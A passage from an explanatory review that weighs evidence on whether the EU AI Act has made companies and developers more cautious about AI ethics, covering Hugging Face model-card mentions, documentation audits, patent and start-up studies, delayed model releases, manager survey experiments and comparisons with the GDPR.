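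The same problem can make the Act look more effective than it is. Deng and colleagues found that companies in many countries made fairness testing and documentation more routine from 2023 onwards. A team in Munich that began regular bias tests in 2024 might therefore credit the Act for a change that a team in Denver may have made without it. In one study from their review, 26 practitioners interviewed in both 2020 and 2023 saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, but even repeat interviews with the same people don't show how much of such a change a law caused.

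People may also describe other companies more negatively than their own. The interviewees in Germany spoke of caution and indifference across the industry, but mostly described their own work as careful. They may have been unusually conscientious, since they had agreed to an interview about compliance. They may also have been reluctant to admit to careless work.

The choice of participants can also hide withholding, because a survey of AI companies samples those that decided to carry on. A founder who abandoned a medical AI product because of the Act may now work on something else and is unlikely to answer.

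## What have developers and companies visibly done since the Act?

So far, public records such as model descriptions, patent filings and release dates show little reaction to the AI Act. These records don't depend on what people choose to tell an interviewer, but they are a weak test of whether the Act makes European practitioners more cautious about implementing ethics principles. They mostly concern paperwork and products, and almost none of them shows whether a team carried out an ethics measure such as a bias audit.

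### Mentions of the Act on Hugging Face

The broadest search for reactions covers Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, datasets and small applications ("Spaces"). In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) set out to collect every public repository (the folder for a model, dataset or Space) created up to 2 September 2026. By then, the transparency duties and the Commission's power to fine general-purpose model providers had applied for a month.

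The search covered the card that describes each repository, users' discussions, and the short notes developers write when they save a change. The search terms were "AI Act", "Artificial Intelligence Act", "AIA" and the Act's number, 2024/1689. Two coders independently labelled all 3,332 matches, agreed on 96% of them, and settled the rest together. More than half of the matches were irrelevant or not in English, often because "aia" is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands.

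Of about 4.2 million cards, 1,394 (0.033%) referred to the Act. References were even rarer in discussions (41 of about a million) and in notes on changes (132 of more than 70 million).

| What the card does | Models | Datasets | Spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| States compliance or responsibility | 955 | 116 | 57 |
| Offers material for learning about the Act | 21 | 77 | 39 |
| Anything else, mostly tools for checking compliance | 36 | 18 | 75 |
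| Total | 1,012 | 211 | 171 |

Four in five of these cards make a statement about compliance or responsibility, usually in a sentence or short paragraph. One describes a licence meant to ensure compliance with copyright law, data protection law and the Act. Another passes responsibility to users in the EU by having them acknowledge that the Act applies to their use of the model. A third warns that the system "may qualify as a high-risk AI system". Mojica-Hanke and colleagues observe that such statements focus more on who is responsible than on how anyone complied.

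A sentence that passes responsibility to users doesn't remove any of the provider's duties under the Act. It also doesn't fit any of the three meanings of caution well, because the model's owner has thought about legal risk but may have tested for bias thoroughly, briefly or not at all.

In nine cards, the owners claim that the Act, or part of it, doesn't apply. One argued that a model was not general-purpose because its training took fewer than 10²³ computing operations. That threshold comes from non-binding Commission guidelines and isn't in the Act's own definition. Even when a model falls outside that definition, using it in areas such as hiring can create duties. If this owner skipped any documentation, the reason was misplaced confidence, not caution. In another card, the owner describes the model as "UNCERTIFIED" because no authority exists yet to certify it under the Act. This owner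 withheld a public claim, which is caution in the third sense.

In the clearest product withdrawal, the London company Stability AI retired versions 2.0 and 2.1 of its Stable Diffusion image generators. It announced in a discussion that it did so partly to tidy up its range and partly to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act. Both versions dated from 2022 and had newer successors, so the company probably lost little by retiring them. It may also have acted earlier than it had to, since providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), an overview by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. However, the duty to mark synthetic images starts sooner and would have been a reason to act by 2026.

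Some change notes come closer to describing an ethics measure. One developer recorded a change as "satisfying EU AI Act audit trail requirements". An audit trail lets people check later what a system did, so it supports accountability. But the researchers collected only the titles and messages of changes, not the code, so they couldn't check whether the change worked as described.

Users put little pressure on each other to comply. In fifteen discussions, users accused a repository of breaking the Act, but one user opened ten of these discussions, and others reported that user as a spammer in three of them. Four of the remaining five were about licences and copyright.

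### Why silence is hard to interpret

A developer may comply fully with the Act without mentioning it on a card. Many repositories aren't subject to any of its duties, and the Act doesn't require anyone to name it on a card. The provider of a free, open-source general-purpose model usually needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and can publish both without writing "AI Act". A large company may keep its compliance documents on its own website or show them only to regulators.

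The search also excluded repositories that people can open only after accepting the owner's conditions. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues point out that some owners may have restricted access because of the Act, so the study may have missed some of the reactions it was meant to find.

A model card that doesn't mention the Act isn't evidence of caution either. If the Lyon software house published its hiring model on Hugging Face, it might leave the Act out of the card whether it had postponed its bias audit or run an unusually careful one. If it withheld the model, there would be no card to search.

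The study also doesn't compare regions, because it didn't record where the developers were. The 0.033% figure could be the same even if European developers had halved or doubled their work on ethics. Because the study is a single snapshot, it also can't show whether references to the Act became more common as the duties took effect.

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) also found "only faint traces" of the Act in the privacy documents of language model companies. Only Mistral, a French company, referred to it explicitly, and the policies generally still used GDPR terminology. This is partly because the GDPR requires companies to tell people how they use personal data, which is the purpose of a privacy policy, whereas most of the Act's duties don't belong in one.

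### What the documentation leaves out

Audits of documentation are somewhat more informative, because a few check whether developers write anything about bias. *Regulatory compliance-readiness in the AI Supply Chain* (Kapitsaki, 2026) examined 11,682 Hugging Face datasets, each with a card and at least 500 downloads. According to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, who cite this audit, 3.47% of the cards described their source data and 6.81% (about 800) had a section on bias and limitations.

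These percentages are low, but they don't measure breaches of the Act. Kapitsaki describes the work as preliminary and focuses mainly on privacy law. The Act's duty to examine data for bias will apply to providers of high-risk systems from December 2027, and uploading a dataset doesn't make someone such a provider. Some authors may also have checked for bias without writing about it, while others may have written a general warning without checking anything.

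Model cards seem to discuss bias more often, though not in much depth. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) rated 100 Hugging Face model cards on whether they covered each of 11 topics in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its test scores and the computing power it needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation and 60% covered bias and fairness, but often superficially. Only about 20% discussed interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's workings.

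This audit took its 11 topics from the 100 cards themselves, although Mojica-Hanke and colleagues describe it as scoring the cards against Annex IV, the Act's list of technical documentation for high-risk systems. Mamirov and colleagues drew on Annex IV for a separate scoring system, which they applied to 50 models. An automated search gathered public information about each model, and three AI agents voted on how complete it was. Models from xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

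These three companies are American, but they are also much larger than most of the others, so their scores don't show a regional difference. A low score isn't evidence of a breach either, because providers prepare Annex IV documentation for the authorities and don't have to publish it.

Documentation may have improved. An earlier study by Liang and colleagues found that fewer than half of the models on Hugging Face had a model card, compared with 66% in September 2026. But the newer figure includes any card file, even an almost empty one. Platforms also change how they prompt people to write cards, and without a comparison group we can't tell whether the Act contributed.

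Attention from other users may matter more than the law for how well developers document datasets. *The Operationalization Gap* (Sivizaca Conde, Rößler-von Saß and colleagues, 2026) audited 29,000 dataset descriptions from Hugging Face and Zenodo, a research archive, for the information needed to trace a dataset back to its origins, including who is responsible for it. Complete records were extremely rare. On Hugging Face, datasets that developers had used to train models had fuller records than others, but completeness was more closely related to how much attention a dataset received on the platform. If fear of the Act were driving documentation, use in training should have mattered more, since the Act's documentation duties concern models and systems.

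All these audits cover documents that are mostly voluntary. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* examines one that the Act requires, the public summary of a general-purpose model's training data. The lab found 20 summaries missing and many of the 39 published ones incomplete. For example, most providers named Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, without specifying the version, so readers can't tell which pages were used to train the model.

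A missing summary is better evidence of delay than a missing bias section, because the law requires the summary. However, its absence is a breach only if the deadline for that model has passed. The summary also mainly serves transparency, so a provider can publish a fully compliant one without testing its model for discrimination.

### Medical devices and patents

Studies that compare the periods before and after the Act can estimate its effect better than studies of a single point in time. Those available so far measure innovation, and most treat the Act's announcement as the start of the change, years before its requirements took effect.

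Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, compared regulatory approvals, patent filings and venture capital funding for AI-enabled medical devices before and after the Act's announcement, over a six-year period. They found no sustained, statistically significant change in any of their sources except the data from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The average in the OECD data differed between EU and non-EU countries, but this descriptive comparison doesn't show that the Act caused the difference.

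The main weakness of this result is that other events could also have affected medical devices. A new EU regulation on medical devices began to apply in May 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the Act, and COVID-19 disrupted health care in the same period. Either could have hidden an effect of the Act or created the appearance of one. Devices also take years to develop, so many of those that regulators approved soon after the proposal must have been well into development before it. The result is therefore evidence against a sudden retreat from the market, but not against a slower one.

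In a broader study, *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (2026), the political scientist Slobodan Tomić and the economist Ognjen Dragičević looked at three packages of EU policy: the GDPR, the Green Deal on climate and the AI Act. Their discussion paper, published by the London School of Economics, used 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office and figures on research and development (R&D) spending.

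For the AI Act, one study compared the number of AI patent applications in 2021 with the annual average for 2016–2020. Applications from the EU rose by 97.9%, those from the US by 78.6% and those from the rest of the world by 102.3%. As a rough test of quality, the study also counted only patents with applicants or inventors from several countries, and the EU's growth was still higher than that of the US.

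Tomić and Dragičević's data don't establish that the Act encouraged AI research. They cover only one year after the "shock", 2021, and the Commission didn't propose the Act until April of that year, so many of the inventions in the 2021 applications must have come from earlier work. The EU was also spending heavily on computer chips and digital research. Tomić and Dragičević acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of regulation from that of industrial policy, and the two have a correlation above 0.95 in their data.

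They also built a "synthetic EU", a weighted mix of countries whose AI patenting had followed the EU's path before 2021. It consisted of the US (50%), the UK (22%), South Korea (19%) and Switzerland (10%), with the shares rounded. In 2021, the share of AI patents was 3.8 percentage points higher in the real EU than in this mix. To see whether such a gap was unusual, they repeated the exercise for each of 11 other countries as if it had passed the Act. The EU's result ranked seventh of the 12 (p = 7/12, or 0.583), so a gap like this could easily arise without any law.

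The R&D figures look less favourable to Europe. Between 2018–2020 and 2021–2023, spending rose from 2.13% to 2.22% of GDP in the EU and from 3.21% to 3.55% in the US. The paper stresses that EU spending didn't fall and that the gap with the US had been widening since 2005. But these figures cover the whole economy, so they could hardly show an effect on AI teams.

Patents and R&D budgets don't show how much ethical work a company does. A company that stopped all its bias tests and moved the engineers to new inventions would look more innovative in this study.

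### Student work on start-ups and adoption

Some of the evidence that the Act holds companies back comes from student theses that compare the change over time in two places, a method called difference-in-differences. One thesis used records of more than 55,000 AI start-ups from 2005 to 2023. After the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, the number of new AI start-ups fell in the EU relative to the US, and the result held up in several checks.

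If the Act caused this fall, some would-be founders kept products off the market by never starting a company. But the result depends on the assumption that start-ups in the EU and the US would otherwise have followed similar paths. Between 2021 and 2023, Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised energy prices in Europe, and American investors invested heavily in AI after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Either could have widened the gap. Start-up databases can also add new companies more slowly in some countries than in others.

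A second thesis, *AI in Business* (Ion, 2025, master's, Central European University), reports a more dramatic result with much weaker evidence. It compared AI adoption by businesses in France and the UK and estimated that the Act lowered adoption in France by 35 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.089).

There are good reasons not to rely on this estimate:

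- The data came from a collection that a junior analyst in India had compiled and posted on Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets.
- The only year after the change is 2024, when the Act had entered into force but none of its duties applied.
- Before Ion added control variables, the estimated effect was positive. In the raw figures for 2024, adoption rose in France and fell sharply in the UK.
- The model also implies that British adoption fell by 62 points in 2024 once the controls are taken into account. The thesis itself cites official statistics in which only 15% of UK businesses used AI in September 2024, up from the year before.

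The last point is the most serious, because a rate can't fall by 62 points if it was never that high. Ion warns that the sample is small and that the law's effects may take longer to appear. Even a reliable result would show only whether businesses use AI, not how carefully they test it.

### Products that reach Europe late

Late launches are the most visible sign of caution, and companies often blame European law for them. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, provides the most systematic evidence. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these releases, 11% reached the EU later than the US or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK.

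Across the two markets, the researchers found 68 delays and non-releases, and used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each. They tentatively attributed 56 to regulation, mainly data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data. Nine had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes a statement by John Lidiard, one of the researchers, naming the GDPR as the primary cause.

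The UK has no AI Act, but the extra four percentage points in the EU, or about 15 releases, may not be the Act's effect, because most of the dataset predates the Act's duties. GovAI thinks a more likely explanation is that EU regulators enforced data protection law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applies to language models.

The timing is also evidence against the Act as the cause of delayed releases. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, yet delays became less common over the years, and in the first five months of 2026 the researchers found no publicly released model that reached the EU or the UK late. If those duties were holding releases back, delays should have increased. But the Commission couldn't fine model providers until August 2026, two months after the data end, so the Act could still have an effect that this study was too early to detect.

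Another weakness of the attributions is that they depend on public information, and a company that wants looser rules has a reason to blame the law for a product that wasn't ready. Meta stands out, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU. Such a large difference between companies that face the same laws suggests that business strategy, or the data a company trains on, also matters.

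Delays can also affect only one version of a product. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-performing model, reached EU users of its web app 71 days after American users. Developers in the EU could build on it from the start, so an AI practitioner there might not have noticed any delay.

Companies and commentators have blamed several laws for delays to other products. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, linked Apple's delays to the Digital Markets Act (a competition law for the largest platforms), OpenAI's to the AI Act, and Meta's to the GDPR. None of the AI Act's duties applied when the firm wrote this in November 2024, so the Act could have delayed OpenAI only if the company was acting in anticipation of them.

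Launch dates can rule out some explanations for why products reach the EU late. Euronews (2025) reports that Meta launched its social network Threads in the US in July 2023 and in the EU that December, probably because of privacy concerns. The Act was still a proposal when Threads launched in the US, and it doesn't regulate social networks as such. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the US in December 2024 and in Europe in late February 2025, a few weeks after the Act's first bans took effect. That timing makes it unlikely that OpenAI was waiting to avoid the bans, although it might have used the time to make sure it complied.

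Nearly all of these cases concern a product's release, not the ethical work behind it, but in one case at Meta the delayed product was itself meant to protect people. Taylor Wessing reports that the company's vice president for content policy said European regulation can "slow down the launch of safety and integrity tools like this". The comment tied the delay to the GDPR rather than the AI Act.

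## What do experiments and the GDPR show about how firms react to rules?

In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who hears about a rule, so differences between companies or countries can't explain the result. Only a few experiments have examined AI rules, and none tested the EU AI Act. The GDPR has a much longer record, though most evidence on ethical work under it comes from surveys.

### Telling managers about regulation

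*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) tested how American managers respond to information about AI rules. An earlier working paper by the same four researchers, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), gives the full figures.

In August 2019, 1,245 managers completed an online survey that took about seven minutes. They worked in healthcare, retail or transport, at companies with at least 50 employees. Everyone first read that early adopters were already benefiting from AI. Chance then decided which of five texts came next:

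- The control text said that companies would have to think about strategy, transparency, bias, safety and privacy. It didn't mention regulation.
- The general-law text described the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in the US Congress that would make companies disclose how their AI systems affect safety, fairness and privacy.
- The regulator text described the approach of the agency for the manager's own industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration for healthcare.
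- The existing-law text pointed out that the law on negligence, employment and civil rights already covers companies that use AI.
- The privacy text described the California Consumer Privacy Act, which was about to take effect.

The managers then said how many business processes, from zero to ten, they would adopt AI in during the following year. The average was 3.4. They also rated the importance of five ethical issues and divided an AI budget between six kinds of spending. The table shows how each group differed from the control group. Bold marks the differences that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

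| Text | Processes that would adopt AI | Concern about safety | Concern about privacy | Concern about bias | Concern about transparency | Budget share for AI strategy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General law | **−0.55** | **+0.24** | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.04 | **+3.0** |
| Industry regulator | −0.39 | **+0.30** | +0.09 | +0.15 | **+0.22** | +2.2 |
| Existing law | **−0.62** | **+0.25** | **+0.22** | +0.01 | +0.16 | +2.7 |
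| Privacy law | **−0.44** | **+0.19** | **+0.23** | +0.13 | +0.16 | +0.4 |

The concern figures come from a model that treats each rating as a rough measure of an underlying attitude, so 0.24 means that the attitude shifted by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Concern about the fifth issue, layoffs and other effects on labour, did not change significantly.

The general law is the closest equivalent to the AI Act. Managers who read about it planned to adopt AI in about 16% fewer processes and became more concerned about safety. They didn't become noticeably more concerned about bias, although they read that companies would have to report on bias and discrimination, among other things. This is possibly because the control text also mentioned bias, so both groups had it in mind.

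Lee and colleagues conclude that rules for a particular industry put managers off AI less than a general law does, but the evidence is weak. The two estimates differ by 0.17 processes, which is less than the standard error of either. The regulator text was also stricter in some industries than in others. Transport managers, for example, read that their regulator wanted to remove barriers to innovation.

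The managers didn't cut their total AI budgets. Those who read about the general law moved about three percentage points of the budget into "developing AI strategy", mostly from training staff and buying AI software. The published abstract describes this strategy as including ethical issues, but the survey defined it only as AI strategy compatible with the company's overall business strategy. The extra money could have gone to a bias audit, lawyers or consultants, so the increase doesn't show that managers became more interested in ethics. The cut to training doesn't show less interest either, because that training was in how to code and use AI.

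### More concern, less AI

On average, then, concern about ethics and plans to adopt AI moved in opposite directions. *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*, the researchers' own summary published by Brookings, calls this a trade-off and reports that it was stronger in smaller firms.

Concern about ethics and planned use of AI don't always move in opposite directions, however. Transport managers who read about existing law became more concerned about safety, privacy and transparency, and showed no sign of planning to use less AI. Retail managers who read about the general law planned to use less AI and became less concerned about privacy. A few of these results are probably due to chance, because there were so many combinations of industry, text and issue. Still, they give little reason to think that concern about ethics has to reduce adoption.

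The experiment also can't show that greater concern caused the lower adoption. The text might have raised concern by reminding managers about safety, while fear of lawsuits separately reduced adoption. It also doesn't show whether the managers who became more concerned were the same ones who cut their adoption plans.

These managers became more cautious about using AI and planned to use less of it. They also gave ethics more weight, which might make them more careful. If the AI Act worked in the same way, Europeans would build or buy fewer AI systems and take ethics principles more seriously. That is close to the opposite of the claim that European practitioners are cautious about *implementing the principles*. The survey didn't cover delaying or skipping an ethics measure, though, so it doesn't rule this out.

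### What a stated plan is worth

The managers answered minutes after reading a paragraph about the law, and saying they planned to use less AI had no consequences for them. They might have forgotten the paragraph by the time they next set a budget.

The result for existing law suggests that much of the effect came from reminding managers of the law. Negligence and employment law already applied to every manager in the survey, including the control group, yet a reminder of those laws reduced planned adoption by at least as much as reading about a new bill. The experiment therefore measured how managers respond to thinking about legal risk. A real law also brings deadlines, advice, compliance software and competitors bound by the same rules, any of which could change the response.

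*Beliefs about Bots* (2025), an experiment with German tax advisers, compared stated plans with later behaviour. The researchers gave some firms information about automation, then linked the survey answers to the vacancies that the firms posted between April and August 2025. The information changed the firms' plans to adopt AI but had no effect on their vacancies. The firms hadn't said they would change their hiring, so their plans were accurate on that point. The vacancy data don't show whether the firms adopted the AI. It is therefore risky to infer one kind of behaviour from plans about another, for example by treating plans to adopt less AI as evidence about ethics.

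### What developers do with a policy

Managers decide whether to use AI, but developers have to turn a principle into a working feature. Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, observed 194 graduate students doing this in a course on software engineering and machine learning. Most of the students had already worked or done research as data scientists.

The students received a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the eye. They had about eight hours of work to explain it to the people who would use it. They had to write general information about the system, such as a handbook for nurses, and an explanation of an individual result, such as a handout for a patient. The task therefore applied the ethics principle of transparency in a form that someone can check.

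In the first experiment, 124 students each received one of six versions of a policy at random. Some versions were a single sentence, and others added a detailed list of requirements. The stated purpose was either to help people work with AI or to preserve their dignity, and some versions stated no purpose. Which version students received made almost no difference. They reported the model's accuracy whether or not their policy required it, and they rarely named the organisation responsible for the system, although every version required this in its opening sentence. Nahar and colleagues infer that the students mostly wrote what they found intuitive.

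The following semester, another 70 students got the detailed policy, and this time their grades depended on following it. Compliance rose for almost every requirement, but still only 20% said which personal data the system had used, and 47% explained how to report misuse or harm.

The explanations themselves were hardly better. In both semesters, more than 80% of them would probably have confused anyone without expertise in machine learning. Many students highlighted part of the eye photograph without saying what the highlighting meant. Enforcement did improve one aspect, how well the explanations fitted the way nurses and patients would use the device.

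The comparison between semesters wasn't randomised, and the second group also had clearer instructions about their readers. But the graded policy left out the requirement to name the responsible organisation, and compliance with that requirement didn't improve, which supports enforcement as the cause.

Most of the students didn't know how to write for patients, and many claimed to have complied when they plainly hadn't. A few also resented the task, and one argued that engineers should be "spending more time working on actual systems than writing up documentation". They weren't holding back out of fear of a rule. A company in the same position would have complete paperwork, but its users would be no better informed, which is the symbolic compliance that Edelman described in American employers. A professional team would have more medical knowledge and perhaps a designer, so its explanations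 might be better.

### AI start-ups after the GDPR

Bessen, Impink and Seamans surveyed AI start-ups around the world between January and March 2021, nearly three years after the GDPR began to apply. They published the results in *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022) and the detailed figures in a working paper, *Ethical AI Development* (2022). 225 start-ups answered, and the main analysis covers 160 of them.

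Start-ups that had dealt with the GDPR were more likely to have adopted ethical AI principles than those that hadn't, the opposite of what we would expect if a European law made companies wary of such principles. Overall, 58% of the start-ups had a set of ethical AI principles. After adjusting for size and location, the share was 24 percentage points higher among those with GDPR experience (95% confidence interval: about 8 to 40 points).

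Principles are cheap, so Bessen and colleagues also asked whether start-ups had ever acted on them at a cost to themselves:

| Action | Share of all start-ups | Difference with GDPR experience (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped using some training data | 21% | +18 (significant) |
| Turned down business | 23% | +8 (not significant) |
| Dismissed an employee | 7% | +5 (not significant) |

The working paper's abstract says that start-ups with GDPR experience were more likely to take costly steps "like dropping training data or turning down business", but only the difference in dropping training data is statistically significant.

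Part of even that difference seems to come from how the answers were counted. The survey put these questions to start-ups with principles, and the analysis seems to count all the others as not having acted, so start-ups with GDPR experience would score higher simply because more of them had principles. Of the roughly 93 start-ups with principles, 33, or about 35%, had dropped training data. A 24-point lead in having principles would by itself produce a lead of about 0.24 × 35, or 8 points, in dropping data, leaving about 10 of the 18 points to explain. For turning down business, the same calculation gives almost 10 points, slightly more than the 8 observed. So among start-ups that had principles, those with GDPR experience don't appear to have been more willing to turn down business.

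The definition of GDPR experience is another problem. A start-up counted as having experience if it had created a compliance job, moved resources to compliance or deleted data because of the GDPR. Many companies that the GDPR covered may have done none of these things, and they counted as having no experience. The measure therefore picks out companies that acted on the GDPR, and it isn't surprising that they also acted on their ethics principles. A company that deleted customer photographs could even have reported the deletion both as GDPR compliance and as following its ethics principles.

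Ethics principles were about as common among European start-ups (58%) as among North American ones (61%). European start-ups were more likely to turn down business and drop data because of their principles, but less likely to look for diverse training data and train staff about unconscious bias. The results are mixed, and the response rate was only 6%, but they don't suggest that European start-ups were retreating from ethics.

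Start-ups that worked with large technology companies to get data were 23 points more likely to have ethics principles and 23 points more likely to have turned down business. A partner's rules may influence a small company as much as a regulator's do.

Interviews suggest how a law could lead a company to adopt principles that the law doesn't require. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often cite the GDPR, and more recently the coming AI Act, when they ask their employers to pay for responsible AI work. This argument works best in companies that already have a legal or compliance department.

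### How a law might reach an engineer

A law may change what engineers do partly by changing the companies they work for. Ayalon, Toch and colleagues (2026) tested this idea for the GDPR in *From Regulation to Engineering*, using a survey of 156 software developers in the US from the spring of 2020. About 29% worked for organisations that operated in Europe.

The survey measured four things, each with several statements that developers rated from 1 to 5:

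- **Perceived importance of the GDPR**, for example "Since the GDPR, privacy issues are more frequently discussed at my work".
- **Privacy climate**, which is what developers think their organisation expects of them. One statement was that management is sincere in its efforts to protect users' privacy.
- **Attitudes**, such as whether users should be able to control which information a system collects.
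- **Practices**, such as how often the developer anonymises personal information or encrypts it in transit.

Ayalon and colleagues then estimated how strongly each was associated with the others. Their estimates are in standard deviations, so 0.5 means that a developer one standard deviation higher on the first measure tends to be half a standard deviation higher on the second, with the model's other factors held constant.

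| From | To | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the GDPR | Practices | 0.695 |
| Importance of the GDPR | Climate | 0.456 |
| Climate | Attitudes | 0.414 |
| Attitudes | Practices | 0.353 |
| Importance of the GDPR | Attitudes | 0.135 (not significant) |
| Climate | Practices | 0.019 (not significant) |

The first row is the direct association. There is also an indirect route, in which the GDPR improves the climate, the climate improves attitudes, and better attitudes lead to better practices. A factor in the middle of such a chain is called a mediator. To get the strength of the whole chain, we multiply its links:

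0.456 × 0.414 × 0.353 = 0.067

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.023 to 0.233, so the indirect association is probably real but small, at less than a tenth the size of the direct one. Most of the association between the GDPR and practices doesn't pass through climate, although the paper's title and discussion emphasise it.

The direct association may be inflated because the measure of the GDPR's importance overlaps with the list of practices. One of the statements about importance was "Since the GDPR, we are collecting less personal information", and another was that the law had led the developer to learn new privacy techniques for the job. A developer who agrees with these statements is already reporting better privacy practice.

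### Why the model can't show cause

The arrows in a mediation model come from the researchers' theory. The data only show which answers are correlated, and a different set of arrows can fit the same data equally well.

In a simpler chain with made-up numbers, the GDPR improves a company's climate with a strength of 0.5, and the climate improves practices with a strength of 0.4. The correlation between the GDPR's importance and practices is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The influence could also run the other way. Engineers who already protect privacy could persuade their managers to take it seriously, with a strength of 0.4, and those managers could make the GDPR seem important to their staff, with a strength of 0.5. All three correlations would be the same, so surveying each person only once can't distinguish the two explanations, even though the law has an effect only in the first.

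A common cause, such as the kind of data developers handle, could also produce the pattern. Developers who handle medical records probably have stricter managers, hear more about the GDPR and encrypt more data than game developers do. Ayalon and colleagues acknowledge that their study design limits what they can say about causes.

The study is also limited because it measured how important developers thought the GDPR was, not whether it applied to them. It recorded where each organisation operated, but the final model left this out because it had no significant association with practices. Being subject to the GDPR could still affect practices by influencing how important developers think it is, and the model already includes that perceived importance.

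Ghanavati co-wrote both the survey that suggested Europeans were more cautious and a 2024 survey of 362 software team members in 23 countries. According to Ayalon and colleagues, the later survey found that organisational culture shaped privacy practices more than regional regulation did. This is a reason to doubt any explanation of practitioners' behaviour that relies mainly on where they live.

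Developers may also describe their own practice too favourably. In *Sorry for bugging you so much*, Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025) brought 30 professional developers into a laboratory and examined the code they wrote. One group was told nothing about privacy, another was instructed to comply with privacy law, and a third was given the same instruction and could ask a privacy expert questions by chat. Even with the instruction and the expert, most of the code that had to meet the GDPR didn't. As in the students' explanations, the obstacle was turning the rule into working software.

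### The GDPR and innovation

Economists have stronger evidence about the GDPR's effects on business than about its effects on ethical work, because they can track investment, products and data over time.

Jia, Jin and Wagman, in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), compared venture funding in the EU and the US before and after the GDPR took effect. EU technology ventures fell behind American ones in both the number of deals and the amount raised per deal.

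Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps on Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that new app releases fell by half in the following quarters. Because the store serves users worldwide, these estimates rely more on the timing of the changes than on a comparison with unaffected apps.

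*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. After the GDPR, EU companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than one would expect from comparable American companies.

Missing apps and smaller investments are signs of withholding. The fall in stored data is harder to classify because the GDPR requires companies to limit the personal data they keep, so a privacy engineer may count the fall as a success even if an economist counts it as a lost input. These studies make it plausible that the AI Act could also reduce the number of products, but they aren't evidence that companies protected privacy less in the products they kept.

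Ayalon and colleagues cite research which found that the GDPR affected tracking on American websites much as it did on European ones, so comparisons between the EU and the US may understate its total effect.

### How far the comparison with the AI Act goes

The GDPR and the AI Act have a similar design. Both cover foreign companies that serve people in the EU, set maximum fines as a share of worldwide turnover, require companies to assess risks and keep records, and leave engineers to work out much of the technical detail. If having to interpret a demanding EU law were enough to put companies off ethics principles, the GDPR should have done so, but the start-up survey shows no sign that it did.

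However, the GDPR gave companies a firmer deadline than the AI Act does. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and all of it applied from 25 May 2018, so companies knew exactly how long they could wait. The AI Act's duties start in stages, and the EU has already moved the date for the most demanding ones once, which makes waiting more attractive. This difference weakens the GDPR as a precedent more than any other, because the "caution" in the claim seems to mean delay.

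Enforcement differs as well. The GDPR built on an EU directive from 1995, so most countries already had a data protection authority and companies already had lawyers who knew the basic concepts. Authorities have imposed large fines under the GDPR, including €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023. No authority has fined a company under the AI Act for failing to examine a hiring program's data for bias, because that duty doesn't apply yet. Without such cases, companies have less guidance when they decide how much to do.

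The GDPR also deals mainly with one principle, privacy. This can be hard to engineer, but much of the work consists of recognisable tasks such as deleting old records, encrypting data and limiting who can see it. Fairness has no agreed measure, and most of the students who tried to explain a system to a patient failed. A law that made engineers better at privacy may not have the same effect on fairness and explainability. Bessen and colleagues' data on start-ups give some hope that it could, since GDPR experience was associated with broader AI principles. It was also associated with more bias training, by 14 points, though that difference falls just short of significance at the 5% level.

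Timing may matter most. The start-ups and developers described their work two or three years after the GDPR's duties began, while the survey behind the claim about Europeans took place within two months of the AI Act's entry into force, before any of its duties applied. None of these surveys covered how companies treated ethics principles at the equivalent time for the GDPR, the early summer of 2016. Companies may have hesitated at first and adopted more principles later, in which case the GDPR's record would be compatible with a brief period of caution under the AI Act.

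## How could a survey measure caution about ethics principles?

Familiarity ratings like those Baldwin and colleagues collected can't show which practitioners have put off an ethics measure, and the same rating can cover very different levels of knowledge and experience. Four European engineers might each call themselves "somewhat familiar" with the principle of fairness. One has barely heard of it. Another has run bias tests for years but is modest. The third sits next to a fairness researcher and thinks only people like that colleague are "extremely familiar". The fourth compares results for men and women before every release, but calls this "subgroup validation" and doesn't connect it with a principle named "fairness and justice".

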